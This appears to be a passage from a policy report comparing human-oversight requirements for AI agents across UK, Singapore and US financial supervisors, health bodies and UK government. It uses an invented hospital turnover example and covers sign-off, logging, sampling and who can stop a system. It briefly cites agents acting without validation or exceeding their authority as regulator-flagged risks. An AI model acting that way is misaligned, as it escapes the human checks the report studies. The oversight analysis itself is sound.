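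The hospital could close much of this gap by adapting IMDA's idea of stopping for unusual behaviour so that the software also stops for unusual results. The software could compare the agents' count of leavers with the personnel department's and stop the analysis if the two differ by more than 5 per cent. In the invented example, the agents count 300 leavers and the department counts 210, so the agents' figure is 43 per cent too high and the work stops before the analyst calculates any rates. The exit interviews have no independent total to compare against, so the hospital would need a checkpoint before the finding is used, such as requiring someone to read a sample of the original interviews before anyone moves money because of the finding.

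## What financial supervisors, health institutions and public bodies require

The AI Act leaves each deployer to choose who oversees a high-risk system. Banks, hospitals and government departments already have people who sign off on other people's work, and their supervisors have mostly extended those arrangements to AI instead of creating new ones.

### A senior manager answers for the agent

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the AI. The firm must also show that it understands how autonomous its systems are, what risks they create and which controls will manage those risks in real time and under stress.

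Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, so it is clear who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. The FCA can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An FCA official said in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the regulator would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents. If the hospital worked this way, its personnel director would have to answer for giving one analyst forty reports a day.

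The FCA is less specific about where a person should step in. According to Albu, it worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate advice to consumers, who can approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) likewise reports that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Like most of Singapore's checkpoints, these limits don't cover an agent that only reads, so a British bank whose agents draft memos about clients would have to rely on its general duties.

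The Consumer Duty binds firms to avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. According to Business Quarter, existing rules already cover governance, monitoring of customer outcomes and remedial action. The FCA has no plans for a separate AI rulebook. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes the FCA's Mills Review, which found that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound", but the law firm also asks what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop.

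The FCA helps firms test AI through its AI Lab, which includes a sandbox for experiments and a live testing scheme. The FCA draws on both for the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). A product that begins by displaying financial information may later gain functions that need the FCA's authorisation, so a firm needs to keep checking its legal position. The FCA intends to keep assessing such services as they change.

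### What Singapore and FINRA add

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities and decide how much risk to accept. As in the UK, institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

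The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) lets institutions match their controls to the risk. *Fintech 2026* (Ang and Samynathan, 2026) describes the draft guidelines, which called for an inventory of AI uses, with each rated by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relied on it. Reliance depends partly on how much people are involved. This gives institutions an incentive to add reviewers, because doing so can lower a system's rating whether or not the reviewers catch any errors.

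MAS has also worked with the industry on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers how a system authorises an agent's actions, when it calls in a person and what it records about consequential decisions. SAFR is closer to a checkpoint design than anything reported about the guidelines. However, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had not committed to making it mandatory.

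The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, first dealt with AI agents in the 2026 edition of its yearly report on its findings. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists agents that act without human validation or exceed their authority among the risks, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* adds agents that are hard to audit or that mishandle sensitive data. The consultancy iason summarises the suggested controls as access restrictions, tracking of actions and defined limits on behaviour. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the 2027 edition calls for tighter controls on AI.

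These suggestions are optional. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that firms "may want to consider" them. However, FINRA does expect some human oversight or quality testing when a firm uses generative AI in its supervision.

| Text | Status | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCA's approach to agentic AI | Expectations that explain binding rules | Now |
| MAS guidelines | Final supervisory expectations, not law | Oversight and risk systems from 7 October 2027, controls over each system's life cycle from 7 October 2028 |
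| SAFR | Voluntary framework | No date |
| FINRA's yearly report | No new rules | Now, through examinations |

None of these is still a draft, but MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. Whether a document is binding also matters less than it seems. FINRA's 2026 report created no rules, but GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* explains that FINRA's examiners would look at how firms manage the risks named in that report. A broker that ignored it would have to explain why to the examiners.

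### Logs, and how large a sample is enough

Of the three supervisors, FINRA is the most concrete about records. Debevoise reports that FINRA wants firms to monitor and log prompts and outputs, and to track which version of a model they used and when. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, adds that existing retention rules apply to AI-generated text, depending on who receives it. US securities rules require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. A log of messages between agents might not count as a business communication, so a broker could keep the final report and delete the agent messages that explain it without breaking this rule.

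FINRA's approach also includes sampling. According to RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA’s 2026 agenda*, subject experts should check a structured sample of outputs, but it gives no sample size. Some simple arithmetic helps here. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong output is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a sample of n items contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/n. This limit is 14 per cent for a sample of 20, about 5 per cent for 60 and 1 per cent for 300.

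All this assumes that the expert recognises an error on sight, which is not true of the hospital's 90 miscounted nurses.

### Before an agent reads patient records

Financial supervisors mostly look at how a firm runs a system, while health institutions focus much more on what happens before anyone accesses a record. The World Health Organization's non-binding *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) holds that people should stay in control of medical decisions and recommends points of human supervision upstream and downstream of an algorithm. In 2024 the organisation published further guidance on large generative models, warning of automation bias and recommending independent audits after release.

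For research in England, an ethics committee reviews the protocol before work begins. The protocol sets out the research question, the records the team will use, who will see them and how the team will protect them. A team that wants to use identifiable patient records without consent normally also needs a separate approval. If the team later wants to make a substantial change, it must seek approval again.

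Agents fit badly into this arrangement because they plan as they go. A planner that requests psychiatric notes partway through has left the approved protocol, even if the request is sensible. It is probably safest to give the retriever access only to the tables in the protocol, so that the request fails and a person has to decide whether to seek an amendment. A review committee would want to know about such a refusal, so Alzahrani and Alaskar's advice that committees ask whether the log includes refused actions is useful here.

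Hospitals and research bodies also control where the analysis happens. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English general practice records, is a strict example. Researchers write their code using dummy data and never see an individual patient's record. The platform runs the code on the real records and publishes a log of what ran, and trained staff check the results before release. An agent could write code in the same way, but a dummy payroll file would probably lack the later salary payments that reveal the 90 nurses who stayed.

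In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance on AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A hospital that uses one must assess what could go wrong, and a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician, is responsible for that assessment. The clinician who saw the patient then reviews and signs off the draft before it enters the record.

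This last check is stronger than most in this field because the clinician was in the room with the patient. If the draft lists no allergies but the patient mentioned penicillin, the clinician can catch the error from memory. The reviewers at Mass General Brigham, who also worked in a secure environment, had only the notes and the agents' excerpts. The personnel analyst is in the same position, having never met most of the 90 nurses.

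Few of these requirements would apply to the turnover question. The nurses are staff, not patients, and a personnel department's analysis of its own workforce is usually not research, so an ethics committee would not normally review it. The hospital may therefore scrutinise an agent that reads a patient's blood pressure more closely than one that reads its own nurses' diagnoses. It could still use the protocol form for the turnover analysis.

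### Consultation responses in the UK

Government departments also hold confidential records. The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025), guidance for civil servants, makes meaningful human control at the right stages one of its ten principles. Central departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public.

Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, shows what "the right stages" can mean. Departments receive thousands of free-text answers when they consult the public, some of them containing personal stories. Consult works in three steps:

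1. A language model reads the responses and proposes a list of themes.
2. Officials correct the list.
3. A language model assigns each response to the themes.

A fixed program decides what happens next and the model only fills in each step, so the system is not an agent in the sense used here, let alone a multi-agent system.

The tool was first used live in 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures that received just over 2,000 responses. Officials also read every response, and the UK government reported that the tool had found nearly the same themes as the officials. Having officials read every response too is a sensible way to start, although similar themes don't prove that the tool put each response under the right one.

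The government reported that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. At 30 seconds each, they would have read 2,640, or about 5 per cent. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often a common error occurs, but much less useful for finding the single response from an engineer who has noticed a safety problem nobody else mentioned.

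The hospital could copy Consult almost directly for its exit interviews, which are the same kind of material. Its personnel analyst would correct the list of reasons for leaving before any agent counts them, read all the interviews the first time, and read a sample after that.

### Who signs and who can stop it

The examples from the three settings put their signatures in quite different places.

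| Question | Finance | Health | UK consultations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs off? | Senior managers answer for the system, and the firm decides who approves outputs | An ethics committee for a research protocol, and a clinician for each drafted note | Officials, for the list of themes |
| What must they see? | The system's autonomy, risks and controls | The protocol, or the draft note | The proposed themes |
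| How much do they check? | A sample of no fixed size | Every drafted note | Every response at first, then far fewer |
| How long do records last? | At least three years for US brokers' business communications | Normally eight years after the last treatment, for adults' hospital records in England | Each department sets its own periods |
| Who can stop the system? | The firm | The hospital, and for research the committee can withdraw its approval | The department |

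Research is the exception in the last row, because someone outside the team can stop the work. In the other fields, the people who wanted the system are often the ones who would have to switch it off. A financial regulator can step in, but it will rarely hear about one bad report in time to intervene. According to Albu, the FCA is prepared to use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation.

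The retention periods were also written for other purposes. It makes sense to keep emails for three years to settle disputes, or hospital notes for eight years to treat patients. Applying those periods to a full log of the agents' messages would make the problem with the AI Act's six-month minimum far worse.

A mixture of arrangements is probably best for the hospital's turnover report. A director would answer for the system, as in finance, and the personnel analyst would approve a protocol that names the tables and defines who counts as a leaver. Someone outside the personnel department should be able to stop the report.

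### Cost and delay

Firms worry more about who will do the work of oversight than about the principle. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed a paper from Hong Kong's monetary authority, but that smaller banks could struggle to govern their models. A small bank may have to hire a specialist team for three systems, whereas a large bank can spread the cost of the same team over hundreds. The research firm Gartner, cited by The Star, expects companies to drop more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value. Gartner doesn't blame regulation, but a project with thin margins can't afford much human review.

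Supervisors have mainly responded by giving firms flexibility and time to comply. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms can tailor their approach to their own risks, and that the last of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines won't apply until two years after publication. Twenty-four financial firms helped write a toolkit for following the guidelines. To address delays, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in London offers testing services that let firms try out a product with the regulator's support before launch.

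Proportionality is a reasonable approach for a bank that uses AI to sort its post. It helps a small bank with one powerful system less, because the system's risk doesn't shrink with the size of the bank. The bank must also guess what an examiner will consider proportionate, which adds to its costs.

The 22 hours of expert checking in the water review would cost £660 at £30 an hour (an invented rate), nearly three times what the AI cost. Reading all 50,000 responses at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours and cost about £12,500 at the same rate. The cost of review is better compared with the cost of doing the job by hand, but firms that object to it often compare it with the cost of the model.

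### Rules for one agent at a time

The published summaries of the FCA's, MAS's and FINRA's texts describe no duty specific to agents passing work to one another. The Star mentions that the speed at which agents interact magnifies risks to governance and financial stability, but this warning carries no required control. The NHS England guidance deals with a tool that drafts one note, and the World Health Organization's 2021 principles predate the use of such systems. The British principle of human control at the right stages could cover handoffs, but it leaves each department to work out which ones.

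General duties still apply to the whole system, so a bank can't escape them by splitting a task among five agents. In practice, though, a firm can truthfully report that every agent has an owner, a narrow permission and a log, while nobody has checked how the retriever's choice of field affects the analyst's result. The hospital could address this by giving each handoff its own line on the form its director signs. Each line would list the data passed, the person who checks it and the person who can stop it there. For the handoff from retriever to analyst, the line would have to name the person who compares the 300 leavers with the personnel department's 210.
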